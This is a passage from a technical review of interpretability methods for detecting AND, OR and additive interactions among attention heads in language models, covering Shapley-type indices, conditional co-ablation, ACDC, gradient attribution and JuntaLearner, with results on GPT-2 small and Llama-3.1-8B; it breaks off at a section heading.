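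The interaction of three components is the joint damage that remains after subtracting the three single damages and the three pairwise interactions. Written out in damages, it is

I(A, B, C) = D(A, B and C) − D(A and B) − D(A and C) − D(B and C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, give the general rule, which works by inclusion and exclusion. Start with the damage from ablating the whole set, subtract the damage for every subset with one component fewer, add the damage for every subset with two fewer, and continue with alternating signs. (They compute interactions on performance, which reverses the sign for pairs but not for triples.)

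The table applies the rule to four idealised groups of three. The last column is an average explained below.

| Group | Damage, one ablated | Damage, two ablated | Damage, three ablated | Pair interaction | Triple interaction | Shapley pair index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | +1 | −1/2 |
| Three-way OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1/2 |
| Any two of three needed | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |
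| Additive | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The triple interaction is also the change in a pair's interaction when the third component is removed. In the three-way OR, A and B don't interact while C works, but without C they form an ordinary two-way OR gate, so their interaction rises from 0 to +1. In the three-way AND, it rises from −1 to 0, because once C is gone, removing A or B has no further effect. In the group that needs any two of three, it falls from +1 to −1, because the model needs only one of A and B while C works but needs both without C.

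The AND and OR gates therefore have the same triple interaction. The rule that positive means OR-like and negative means AND-like holds only for pairs. For a full AND gate, the sign of the interaction among all inputs alternates as the number of inputs increases. For a full OR gate, that interaction is always +1, and the interaction for every smaller subset is zero. To identify a three-way gate, a researcher needs the individual damage figures as well as the triple interaction. Measuring them takes eight runs, including the intact one. If the eight averages had equal and independent errors, the triple interaction's error would be about 2.8 times that of a single average, compared with twice for a pair.

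Patching single heads in both directions helps with some of these gates. Denoising any one head in a three-way OR restores the behaviour, so a denoising sweep should find all three. But neither direction detects a gate that needs any two of three heads. Noising one head still leaves the two clean heads the gate needs, and denoising one head supplies only one, so all three heads would look irrelevant in both sweeps. Ablating pairs does reveal this gate, although each pair then looks like a complete OR gate.

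### How averaging can hide a gate

A pair's interaction can depend on which other components are working, so some researchers average it over many contexts. The Shapley interaction index, from cooperative game theory, averages the pair's interaction over random orderings of the components, where the pair counts as one unit and only the components before it are working. With three components, the third is equally likely to come before or after the pair, so the index is the plain average of the pair's interaction when the third is working and when it isn't.

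This average detects the three-way OR that the pair test misses, because half its weight falls on the context where the third head is absent. But for the group that needs any two of three heads, the average of +1 and −1 is zero, the same as for an additive group. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this gate as an argument against the index. They also show that the index inflates effects. In a three-way AND, each pair's score has magnitude 1/2, so the three pairs total 3/2, although the behaviour's total value is only 1.

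Their alternative, the Shapley-Taylor index, gives more weight to contexts in which few other components are active, and its scores add up to the model's total performance. When it scores only single components and pairs, it gives every pair in the any-two gate a score of 1/3 in size instead of zero. But every pair in a three-way AND gets the same 1/3, and single components get zero in both gates, so the scores don't distinguish the two gates. Adding a score for the triple does.

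The proof by Aghilar and colleagues about signed pair scores concerns a similar case, in which the correct output is 1 when an odd number of three inputs are 1, and ablating an input replaces it with a random bit. Ablating one input makes the output equally likely to be right or wrong, and ablating more does no further damage, so the damage is 1/2 whichever inputs are ablated. This is the three-way AND pattern at half the size. One family of indices gives every pair a score of zero. Another, which includes the Shapley interaction index, spreads the three-way effect over the pairs, giving each a score of magnitude 1/4, although two inputs give no information about the output without the third.

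In the ten-head experiment described earlier, they fix this by keeping each pair's extreme AND-like and OR-like values instead of the average. This distinguishes all four groups in the table. A three-way AND has only an AND-like value, a three-way OR has only an OR-like value, the any-two gate has both, and an additive group has neither.

In the IOI circuit, extremes also reveal the contribution of heads that look useless on their own. With the other nine heads ablated, name-mover 10.0 lowers the logit difference by 0.24, but in its best context it raises the difference by 0.78. For previous-token head 4.11, the figures are −0.02 and +0.44. Finding the extremes requires a run for every subset of heads, and the number of subsets doubles with each head added.

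### The cost of testing every group

Gong and colleagues timed single ablations on one GPU with 48 prompts. Ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads once took 2.9 seconds, and doing the same for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took 180 seconds. At those rates, exhaustive searches would take roughly this long:

| Model | Pairs | Time for pairs | Triples | Time for triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 10,296 | 3.5 minutes | 487,344 | 2.7 hours |
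| Llama-3.1-8B | 523,776 | 26 hours | 178 million | 1 year |

Testing every triple is therefore feasible in GPT-2 small, the model that most of this research uses, and even the 17 million groups of four would take only about four days. False positives are a harder problem there than compute, because a test at the 95 percent level would flag about 24,000 triples even if none of them interacted. In larger models, researchers need a way to avoid testing most groups.

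### Conditional co-ablation

The method that Gong and colleagues call conditional co-ablation starts from a set of heads that a researcher already knows, such as the three name-movers, and looks for heads that become more important without them:

1. Run the intact model and record the logits of every token in the vocabulary.
2. Ablate each remaining head alone and measure how far the logits move.
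3. Ablate the known set and record the logits again. This is the new reference point.
4. With the known set still ablated, ablate each remaining head in turn and measure how far the logits move from the new reference.
5. Subtract the size of the effect in step 2 from the size in step 4, and rank the heads by this growth.

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Computing it doesn't require knowing the right answer. But variance doesn't show the direction of the changes, so a head that becomes more harmful can rank as high as one that becomes more helpful.

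One pass over the heads covers interactions of every order, for a reason that takes only a subtraction to see. Recall that a joint effect is the sum of the interactions of all subsets, counting a single head's effect as its own interaction. Suppose the known set is A and B, and the candidate is C. Write out the sum for A, B and C together, then subtract the sum for A and B. Every term without C cancels, which leaves C's own effect plus its interactions with A, with B, and with both:

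growth in C's effect = I(A, C) + I(B, C) + I(A, B, C)

The same cancellation works for a known set of any size. It is exact for the change in the logits, but the ranking uses the change in the size of the effect, which isn't a sum of interactions.

### Choosing what to remove

The researcher has to supply the known set, and the right number of heads to remove depends on the gate. Applying the formula to damage in the four groups gives these values for how much more the remaining head matters:

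| Group | Growth after removing one member | Growth after removing two members |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way AND | −1 | −1 |
| Three-way OR | 0 | +1 |
| Any two of three needed | +1 | 0 |
| Additive | 0 | 0 |

Removing one member of a three-way OR doesn't reveal the effect of either remaining member, because the other can still produce the behaviour. Removing two members of the any-two gate doesn't reveal the effect of the third, because the behaviour is already gone. In the any-two case, the interactions are +1, +1 and −2, which sum to zero. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that interactions of different orders can cancel, so zero growth doesn't rule out a gate.

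Knowing some members of a three-way OR makes the others much easier to find. In GPT-2 small, a researcher who knows two members can find the third in one pass over the other 142 heads. A researcher who knows only one can ablate it together with every pair of the other 143 heads, which takes 10,153 joint runs instead of the 487,344 needed to test every triple. If no member is known, a denoising sweep is the least compute-intensive way to look for one.

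### Recovering the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method by removing the three name-movers of GPT-2 small and ranking the other 141 heads. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that it places a randomly chosen backup name-mover above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Ranking | Heads compared in | Runs | AUC |
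|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | Intact model | 141 | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate | Intact model | 12 forward, 12 backward | 0.665 |
| Effect once the name-movers are gone | Ablated model | 142 | 0.758 |
| Growth, counting pair interactions only | Both | 567 | 0.927 |
| Growth, all orders | Both | 283 | 0.941 |

Most of the gain comes from comparing the two states. Heads that matter everywhere rank high in both, so the subtraction removes them. But the top eight heads in the best ranking include only four of the eight backups, and the top 20 include six. The AUC can be high even when half the shortlist is wrong, because 133 of the 141 candidates are not labelled as backups. Some of the unlabelled heads may also compensate, and the labels are doubtful for heads such as 10.10.

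A method that uses no ablation did nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.93. It ranks heads by how closely the size of their output correlates with that of the name-movers across prompts in the intact model. This is consistent with the proof that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head, because the proof covers measurements of one head at a time and this ranking compares heads with each other. Replacing each ablation with a simple gradient estimate compares the two states with much less compute, needing one forward and one backward pass per state, and gave an AUC of 0.911.

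The ranking depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in damage, in how far they moved the logits, and in depth. Removing these sets instead of the name-movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40, which is worse than chance. Adding unrelated heads to the name-movers also lowered the AUC, to 0.74 with four added.

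These results provide little evidence about three-way gates, however. Counting only pair interactions takes twice as many runs but lowers AUC by just 0.014, so higher-order interactions add little on this task. Removing a single name-mover gives an AUC of 0.94, whereas it would have revealed nothing in a strict OR gate among several heads. The backups respond gradually, which makes them easy to find by removing only some of the name-movers, and the method's main theoretical advantage over pair tests remains mostly untested in a real model.

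Gong and colleagues then applied a version of the completeness test, removing the name-movers from the whole model and from a circuit without backups. The resulting falls in the logit difference differed by 0.47. Adding the method's top eight heads to the circuit reduced this gap to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the eight labelled backups and 0.50 for random heads. The eight heads with the largest effects in the ablated model reduced it further, to 0.18, but only one of them is a labelled backup, so a small gap doesn't show that a researcher has found the right heads.

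A stricter test removed the name-movers along with either the method's top eight heads or the labelled backups, then compared the resulting logit differences on each prompt. They differed by 0.99 on average, which Gong and colleagues call a close match. That gap is smaller than the 1.24 for random heads, but still large compared with the 1.30 of damage from removing the labelled heads.

### Other mechanisms and models

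Evidence from outside the backup circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues removed name-movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads or duplicate-token heads, using three prompt formats for each. To measure how much each remaining head compensated, they froze it at its output from the intact model and recorded the further loss. The rank correlation between growth and this measure was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12 (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). The correlation was about 0.2 for name-movers and induction heads and near zero for duplicate-token heads. Growth therefore poorly predicts how much a given head compensates, even for the name-movers, where it recovers the labels best.

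The earlier induction experiments compared the method's choices with random heads. A fairer comparison is with each model's next-strongest induction heads, which the method's choices beat in five of the eight models. Heads chosen by a gradient-based score from the intact model caused 6.9 times the damage of random heads on average across model families, slightly more than the 6.7 times for the method's choices. Both averages depend heavily on Qwen2.5-7B, where each ratio was about 22. On this task, a researcher would lose little by skipping the second state.

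### Interaction scores for larger models

Two studies estimate Shapley-type interactions among heads in models where testing every group is impractical. In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) scored heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters). Bouchaffra recorded which positions each head attended to most on 500 maths problems, then calculated the entropy of these records, a measure of how varied they were. A head's score is its entropy plus half the information it shares with each other head in its layer.

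The calculation uses no ablation, so it can't show that two heads depend on each other or can replace each other. Two heads may attend to the same words but copy different things from them. The score also omits all interactions among three or more heads on the grounds that they are weak or mostly redundant. However, the one triple value that Bouchaffra gives for GPT-2 has a magnitude of about 5.4, compared with 5.4 to 6.2 for the pairs.

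The values themselves may be an artefact of the sample size. With 500 problems, entropy can't exceed ln 500, or about 6.215. It reaches this limit when a head's record is different on every problem. If two heads both reach the limit, so does their joint entropy, and their shared information comes out as 6.215 + 6.215 − 6.215 = 6.215 even if the heads are unrelated. Nearly every pair in BERT's first layer has a value of about 6.215. Bouchaffra reads this as uniform redundancy, but the limit alone would produce the same result. The scores still had some practical use. Pruning the lowest-scoring 20 percent of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38 for random pruning. This supports the ranking of single heads, although random pruning is a weak comparison.

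In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ablate heads to find interactions among two or more of them. They took 96 heads at a time from three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroed random subsets and recorded accuracy on 120 multiple-choice history questions. After 5,000 subsets, they fitted a large collection of decision trees to predict accuracy from which heads were present. A tree that splits on one head and then on another represents an interaction between them, so they could calculate interactions of any order from the fitted trees. The runs took about 2.5 hours on one GPU. Testing all 4,560 pairs would take about as long, and testing all 142,880 triples would take nearly three days.

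Interactions accounted for a larger share of the fitted effects in the last three layers than in the first three, mainly because of interactions between heads in the same layer. Keeping the heads selected by the fit also gave better results on the 111 remaining questions than keeping those selected by an additive model. This is good evidence that additive scores miss something in a model of this size. The evidence for gates is less direct. First, accuracy measures only final decisions, so heads with additive effects can look like an OR gate. Second, after zeroing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining output in each layer to compensate for the number lost, so each head's influence depended on how many others in its layer were present. This scaling alone could create some same-layer interactions.

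Fitting trees works best when inputs that interact strongly as a group also interact strongly in smaller groups. A three-way OR meets this condition, because a random subset sometimes lacks the third head and the other two then interact. The trees did poorly in simulations where each effect depended on five inputs jointly, with no interactions among fewer. Butler and colleagues found the favourable pattern in how models respond to missing words and image patches, but they didn't check it for attention heads. They also report only the total strength of the interactions in each group of layers. To establish a particular gate, a researcher would have to test each of the strongest triples from the fit with the eight runs described above.

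## Circuit discovery methods that look for gates

Before testing a suspected gate, researchers need a shortlist of components, which they usually get from a circuit discovery algorithm. These algorithms search the connections between components for the ones a task depends on. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 such connections. Most algorithms test one connection at a time, starting from the clean prompt, so they find AND gates more reliably than OR gates. Chen and colleagues try to correct this by comparing two searches, and a newer method called JuntaLearner patches heads in sets.

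### Greedy removal keeps one branch of an OR gate

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), the algorithm that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats the model as a graph. The nodes are components, and each edge carries one component's output to another. To remove an edge, ACDC overwrites the value it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. The search works backwards from the output:

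1. Start with the complete graph.
2. At each node, remove one incoming edge temporarily.
3. Measure how much further the output probabilities move from those of the intact model.
4. If the increase is below a threshold, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise put it back.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

ACDC's search is greedy because it never revisits a decision, and each removal affects the later tests. Suppose two heads each output 1 and feed the OR gate min(1, x + y). Removing the first head's edge leaves the gate's output at 1, so ACDC discards the edge. Removing the second head's edge then lowers the output to 0, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested the edges in the opposite order, it would have kept the other one. With an AND gate, removing either edge lowers the output, so ACDC keeps both.

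Conmy and colleagues confirmed the problem on a one-layer transformer that they built to contain an OR gate, where ACDC kept only one of the two inputs. By default, ACDC tests later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. Head numbers are arbitrary, so the edge that ACDC keeps is not necessarily more important than the one it discards. The order can also matter in trained models. On an induction task in a two-layer model, Conmy and colleagues got better results when they tested each layer's heads in ascending order.

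Any search for a small faithful circuit faces a similar choice. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that if two sets of edges with little overlap make nearly the same contribution to the output, each set gives a circuit that preserves the model's accuracy. The proof treats the model as approximately linear and assumes this redundancy, so it doesn't show how often trained models have alternative circuits like these.

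Researchers can look for a missing branch by deleting the circuit and searching again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this test for circuits that process whether something is alive. The second search found no strong, compact backup circuit, but the paper notes that a backup could be spread over many edges. Deleting a whole circuit can also disable a backup that shares parts with it. In the IOI circuit, for example, the backup name-movers probably use the same S-inhibition signal as the name-movers, so they would have little signal to use if the S-inhibition heads were deleted. In the animacy test, deleting only the most necessary part of the circuit gave the same result, which partly answers this concern.

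### Gradient estimates can miss both branches

ACDC needs a separate run for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it estimates every edge's effect from gradients:

score = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × slope

The slope is how fast the output changes when the input to the receiving component changes slightly. In the OR gate above, the two heads' outputs sum to 2 and the ceiling is 1. A slight change in either head's output leaves the gate's output at 1, so the slope and both edge scores are zero. Chen and colleagues found that EAP misses both inputs in a toy OR gate, and Conmy and colleagues found the same for an older gradient-based score.

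The result depends on where the algorithm measures the slope. The table gives the slope for either input of three toy gates whose inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

| Gate | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Average between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: ReLU(x + y − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| OR: min(1, x + y) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Additive: (x + y)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A variant called EAP-IG averages slopes measured at several points between the clean and corrupted prompts. In these toy gates, the average detects every edge but is the same for all three kinds of gate. Comparing the slopes at the clean and corrupted prompts would distinguish the gates.

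### Correcting gradients inside attention

Edin and colleagues address the OR gate that softmax creates inside an attention head, where weight moves to another position with similar content. They show why gradients almost vanish there. If s is the weight on a position and g is how strongly the output responds to that weight, the slope for the attention score of position j is

sⱼ × Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ), summed over the other positions k

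When two positions hold the same information, their values of g are equal, so the term for that pair is zero. Suppose three positions have scores of 5, 5 and 0, with g = 1 for the first two, which hold useful information, and g = 0 for the third, which doesn't. The first two get weights of about 0.498 each, and the third gets 0.003. The slope with respect to either of the first two scores is only about 0.0017, even though the head depends on those two positions together.

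Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), flattens the attention weights when calculating gradients by dividing the attention scores by 2 before softmax. In this example, that raises the third position's weight to about 0.04, and the expression above then gives about 0.019. GIM also holds the normalisation scale constant and halves gradients where two inputs are multiplied together, to avoid counting an AND-like effect twice.

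To check that this kind of OR gate occurs in real models, Edin and colleagues looked for important attention weights that shared a head with others making similar contributions. They found such cases in every input, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In the cases they plotted, ablating the two largest scores together consistently did more damage than ablating each alone did in total, so the interactions were OR-like.

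GIM also did well on a public benchmark for circuit discovery. Its average area under the faithfulness curve was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the better of two EAP-IG variants and 0.93 for EAP. But it was only about as good as EAP-IG on a measure that penalises any departure from the intact model's performance. The softmax correction probably isn't the main reason for the gains. When Edin and colleagues removed GIM's corrections one at a time in a related task, scoring the importance of input words, removing this one usually did the least harm.

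GIM also assumes that every perturbation changes all the interacting attention scores at once, an assumption Edin and colleagues call naive. It can find inputs that ordinary gradients miss, but it gives each edge a single score and doesn't identify the gate.

### Labelling gates by comparing two circuits

Chen and colleagues do label gates. They use the contrast described earlier, in which noising finds the edges into an AND gate, denoising finds those into an OR gate, and both find those into an ADDER gate. This leads to a simple procedure:

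1. Find one circuit by noising, keeping the edges whose corruption changes the output of a clean run.
2. Find another by denoising, keeping the edges whose restoration changes the output of a corrupted run.
3. Adjust the searches so that both circuits have about the same number of edges.
4. Label edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER.

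The procedure runs two searches instead of testing every combination. Chen and colleagues used it with ACDC, EAP and EdgePruning, a method that uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

The labels fit the theory best with EAP, because a gradient taken on the clean prompt misses every edge of an ideal OR gate. ACDC and EdgePruning keep one of these edges. Denoising also finds that edge, so the procedure labels it ADDER and labels only the remaining edges OR. The procedure also mislabels one edge of an AND gate as ADDER, because a greedy denoising search keeps one edge when it should keep none. Chen and colleagues describe this partial recovery, but their labelling rule doesn't account for it. A two-input AND or OR gate found with ACDC should therefore get one correct label and one ADDER label.

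### Faithful circuits and complete circuits need different edges

Chen and colleagues use the gates to explain why a circuit can be faithful but incomplete. To reproduce the model's behaviour, a circuit needs every AND edge and every ADDER edge, but only one edge from each OR gate. They test completeness by removing the circuit from the model and measuring how far performance falls. The full drop requires removing every OR edge and every ADDER edge, but only one edge from each AND gate, since losing one disables the gate. This would explain why most discovery methods rely on noising, which finds everything that a small, faithful circuit needs.

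They illustrate the rule with a six-edge circuit:

- A₁ and A₂ feed B₁ through an AND gate.
- A₃ and A₄ feed B₂ through an OR gate.
- B₁ and B₂ feed C through an ADDER gate, and only C connects to the output.

The smallest faithful circuit has five edges and leaves out one of the two OR edges. By their rule, the smallest complete circuit also has five edges and leaves out one AND edge. But removing the two edges into C cuts everything off from the output, so a circuit of just those two edges passes the completeness test.

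The discrepancy arises because the proofs assume that each receiver connects directly to the output, but B₁ and B₂ do not. The faithfulness rule can fail for the same reason. If an OR gate takes input from two branches that each contain an AND gate, a faithful circuit can leave out one whole branch, including its AND edges. Because real circuits have many layers, the rules indicate which edges noising and denoising tend to miss but can't be used to count the edges a circuit needs.

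The experiments still support the main prediction about completeness. Chen and colleagues compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges in GPT-2 small on IOI, Greater-Than and a subject-agreement task. Removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising did more damage than removing one of the same size found with noising alone. The difference was largest for EAP, as we would expect if noising with EAP misses OR gates entirely.

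Averaged over the three methods on IOI, the combined circuits were about as faithful to the model as the noising circuits, and the denoising circuits were less faithful. The exception was EAP, whose combined circuits were clearly more faithful than its noising circuits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without a general improvement in faithfulness, it is hard to show that their circuits are better, and they describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. But the theory predicts this result, because the second branch of an OR gate doesn't change the output while the first is working.

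### How well the labels hold up

The most direct check on the labels is the experiment described earlier, in which Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges into the same receiver, 30 times for each receiver. The results matched the definitions, partly because of how the edges got their labels. An edge gets the OR label only if noising did not select it, so removing it alone should have little effect. The results for AND and ADDER edges are more informative, because the labelling rule doesn't guarantee that removing a second edge adds little damage for AND and much more for ADDER.

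The second check concerns stability. If noising keeps an arbitrary edge from each OR gate, repeated searches should return different circuits. Chen and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits differed. The table shows how much smaller that count was for the combined circuits than for the noising circuits on IOI:

| Edges in each circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
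|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

Adding denoising made the circuits more consistent in every case, but the improvement is modest. Two circuits of 5,000 edges can differ on up to 10,000 edges, so a reduction of 509.5 is about 5 percent of the maximum, and the reduction for ACDC is about 1 percent. Chen and colleagues publish only the reductions, so readers can't tell how much the combined circuits still vary. They also attribute the larger reductions in larger circuits to more OR gates, but the reductions for ACDC and EdgePruning grow roughly in proportion to circuit size.

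EdgePruning's combined version may do better simply because it averages the results of a noising search and a denoising search, and averaging two noisy estimates usually gives a more stable one. Comparing it with the average of two noising searches run with different seeds would show how much of the improvement comes from finding OR gates.

Requiring the two circuits to be the same size is another weakness. If a noising circuit has 100 edges and a denoising circuit has 60, the procedure must label at least 40 edges AND, even if the model has no AND gates. Chen and colleagues saw this problem when they varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140 edges, and they chose equal sizes because mislabelling was then acceptably low. But when the circuits are equal in size, removing the edges they share leaves the same number in each, so the procedure finds as many AND edges as OR edges in any model.

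The published proportions also depend heavily on the search method. ACDC gives nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, EAP gives far fewer OR edges, and EdgePruning gives few AND or OR edges. We therefore can't infer from these figures how common each gate is in GPT-2 small.

### Relations that have no label

The three labels leave out inhibition and exclusive-or, although transformers can compute both. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) writes exclusive-or as ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x), which an MLP layer could implement with two units.

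Suppose that components A and B are both active on the clean prompt and both inactive on the corrupted one. The procedure would label the edges as follows:

| Relation at the receiver | Noising finds | Denoising finds | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active when exactly one input is active | A and B | A and B | Both ADDER |
| A activates it unless B blocks it | B | A | A is OR, B is AND |

With exclusive-or, the receiver is inactive in both runs, and changing either input activates it. Both searches therefore find both edges, so the gate is mistaken for an ADDER. Removing both edges together would reveal the mistake, because the two changes cancel in an exclusive-or gate but add up in an ADDER gate.

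With inhibition, B keeps the receiver inactive on the clean prompt, so only removing B has an effect. On the corrupted prompt, only restoring A has an effect. The two edges get different labels, and neither label describes the single relation they belong to. This is a practical problem for IOI, where the circuit includes heads that push against the right answer.

One-at-a-time removal also handles exclusive-or badly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a toy network in which some pairs of components cancel each other. Removing either one changes the output, but removing both doesn't, so a greedy search would keep both even though together they contribute nothing.

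Other researchers have adopted the labels. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which studies what happens to circuits when a model is trained further, uses the same combination of noising and denoising. *CLUE* (2025) uses it for unlearning, which aims to make a model forget certain content without losing its other abilities. *CLUE* cautiously treats ADDER gates as OR gates in the circuit to be forgotten and as AND gates in the circuit to be kept, because disabling an OR gate requires cutting every edge and preserving an AND gate requires keeping every edge. This also reduces the harm from confusing ADDER edges with another type.

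### Which IOI functions meet at each gate

Chen and colleagues applied the procedure with ACDC to the IOI task and matched the components to the roles in the published circuit.

| Gate | Inputs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Usually heads with different functions | Duplicate-token and previous-token heads feed an induction head; S-inhibition and induction heads feed a name-mover |
| OR | Nearly always heads with the same function | Several induction heads feed an S-inhibition head; several S-inhibition heads feed a backup name-mover |
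| ADDER | Often MLP layers, or functions from early and late layers | The three name-movers feed the final output |

The pattern makes sense because components with the same function are more likely to be interchangeable. OR gates also tend to connect nearby layers, while ADDER gates span the longest distances. In GPT-2 small, ADDER gates contribute the most to the output.

Joint ablations of whole heads support some of these labels. Ablating the three name-movers together does about as much damage as the three individual ablations added up, which fits an ADDER gate. We would also expect this at the output, because the heads' contributions are added together there before the final normalisation.

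The OR label for S-inhibition heads is less certain. When Aghilar and colleagues tested every subset of ten IOI heads, pairs of S-inhibition heads were more AND-like than OR-like on average. Both results can be right, because an S-inhibition head affects the answer through several receivers, and Chen and colleagues label only its edge into one of them. A direct test of the label would be to remove the edges that run from several S-inhibition heads into the same backup head, first one at a time and then together.

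### Preemption and witnesses

The procedure for labelling gates still starts by testing single edges. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patch sets of heads instead. They start from preemption, as in Mueller's example of Suzy's rock reaching the bottle before Billy's. Vaidyanathan also led *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the source of many of the single-head and pairwise results above.

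Suzy's rock broke the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown, so comparing what happened with what would have happened without her throw shows no effect. Research on actual causality, which asks what caused a particular event, solves this by holding another fact constant, in this case that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. With that fact fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw counts as a cause.

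The fact held constant is called a witness. In a language model, this is a component downstream of the patched ones, fixed at its pre-patch output so that it can't compensate. In GPT-2 small, noising the name-movers as a group lowers the IOI logit difference by 0.14, and noising the backups lowers it by 0.74. With witnesses fixed, the values are 1.16 for the name-movers and 0.60 for the backups, so the name-movers rank first instead. Gong and colleagues used the same idea when they removed the name-movers and froze the backups, but they already knew which heads to freeze.

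Witnesses reveal a component that preempts a backup, but not one input of an OR gate whose inputs are all active at once. The table gives the damage in two idealised cases:

| Relation | Noise A, leave B free | Noise A, hold B fixed | Noise A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B acts only when A is missing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B both act in the intact model | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, B was inactive before the patch, so holding it fixed keeps it inactive. In the second row, B was already active, so holding it fixed preserves the output that makes A unnecessary. Only noising both components works in both cases, so a method that looks for OR gates has to test sets of components.

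### Learning which sets to patch

Testing every set of heads is impossible, so JuntaLearner learns which sets are worth patching. It gives each head a number that determines how likely the head is to be chosen, then repeats these steps:

1. Add random noise to the numbers and choose the k heads with the highest totals. Do this several times to get several sets.
2. Hold some or all of the downstream heads outside each set fixed as witnesses, if the experimenter has chosen to use them.
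3. Noise each set on the same prompts and measure the damage.
4. Use gradients to raise the numbers of heads that increase the damage.
5. When the leading heads stop changing, or the steps allotted to this set size run out, reduce k and continue.

For GPT-2 small, the default set sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, they are 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7. Large sets can include several members of an OR gate, so patching them together can reveal damage that patching any one head would not. Smaller sets then help separate the heads responsible from those that were only patched alongside them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding one odd ball among twelve by weighing progressively smaller groups.

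JuntaLearner ranks the heads by their gradients over the whole training run, after limiting the influence of any one step. It doesn't rank them by their final values because the optimiser rescales each head's updates, so a head with a small, consistent effect can end with as high a value as one with a large effect.

### What JuntaLearner gains

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the rankings on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model did five tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, induction and keeping track of which object is in which box. Besides faithfulness, they used two scores:

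- **Removal** is the damage from noising the top-ranked heads, as a share of the damage from noising every head.

- **Net removal** is removal minus the average damage that noising the same heads does to the model's other tasks.

All three scores average over circuits of different sizes and give more weight to small ones. The table shows the means over the 15 combinations of model and task:

| Ranking | Removal | Faithfulness | Net removal |
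|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and score | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one default per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Single-head noising, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Single-head noising, by absolute size | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The default version barely beats ranking heads by their exact single-head scores. Keeping the sign of those scores, so that harmful heads rank last, improves removal by 0.08, and learning over sets adds another 0.01. The tuned version does better, but its scores are optimistic because Vaidyanathan and colleagues chose the best of 24 to 76 configurations for each combination using the same score they report.

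The small gain is surprising because removal should favour a method that finds OR gates, since removing every input to an OR gate does much more damage than the single-head scores predict. Either OR gates account for little of the damage from the top 25 or so heads on these tasks, or JuntaLearner often misses them. Heads also usually back each other up only partially, so single-head noising may still rank many members of OR gates highly. The default's clearest advantage is in its worst result for net removal, which is 0.21 compared with 0.12 for single-head noising.

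In GPT-2 small, signed single-head noising, signed EAP and the default method scored within a few hundredths of one another on nearly every test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the default beat all the other methods on each score when Vaidyanathan and colleagues pooled the tasks. It was also faster there, taking 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact single-head scores, but it was two to eight times slower in the two smaller models. The compute it needs doesn't grow with the number of heads to test, so its speed advantage should be larger in bigger models.

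The comparison with Matryoshka Attribution, another learned ranking, fits what Chen and colleagues say about OR gates. Matryoshka Attribution trains by patching everything outside the circuit, which rewards faithfulness, whereas JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself. JuntaLearner's default was better on removal in 12 of 15 combinations and on net removal in 13, but Matryoshka Attribution was better on faithfulness in 8. A faithful circuit needs only one branch of an OR gate, while removal needs all of them, so the two goals should favour different heads. But each method was trained for the measure it did better on, which could produce the same pattern without any OR gates.

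### Whether sets and witnesses help

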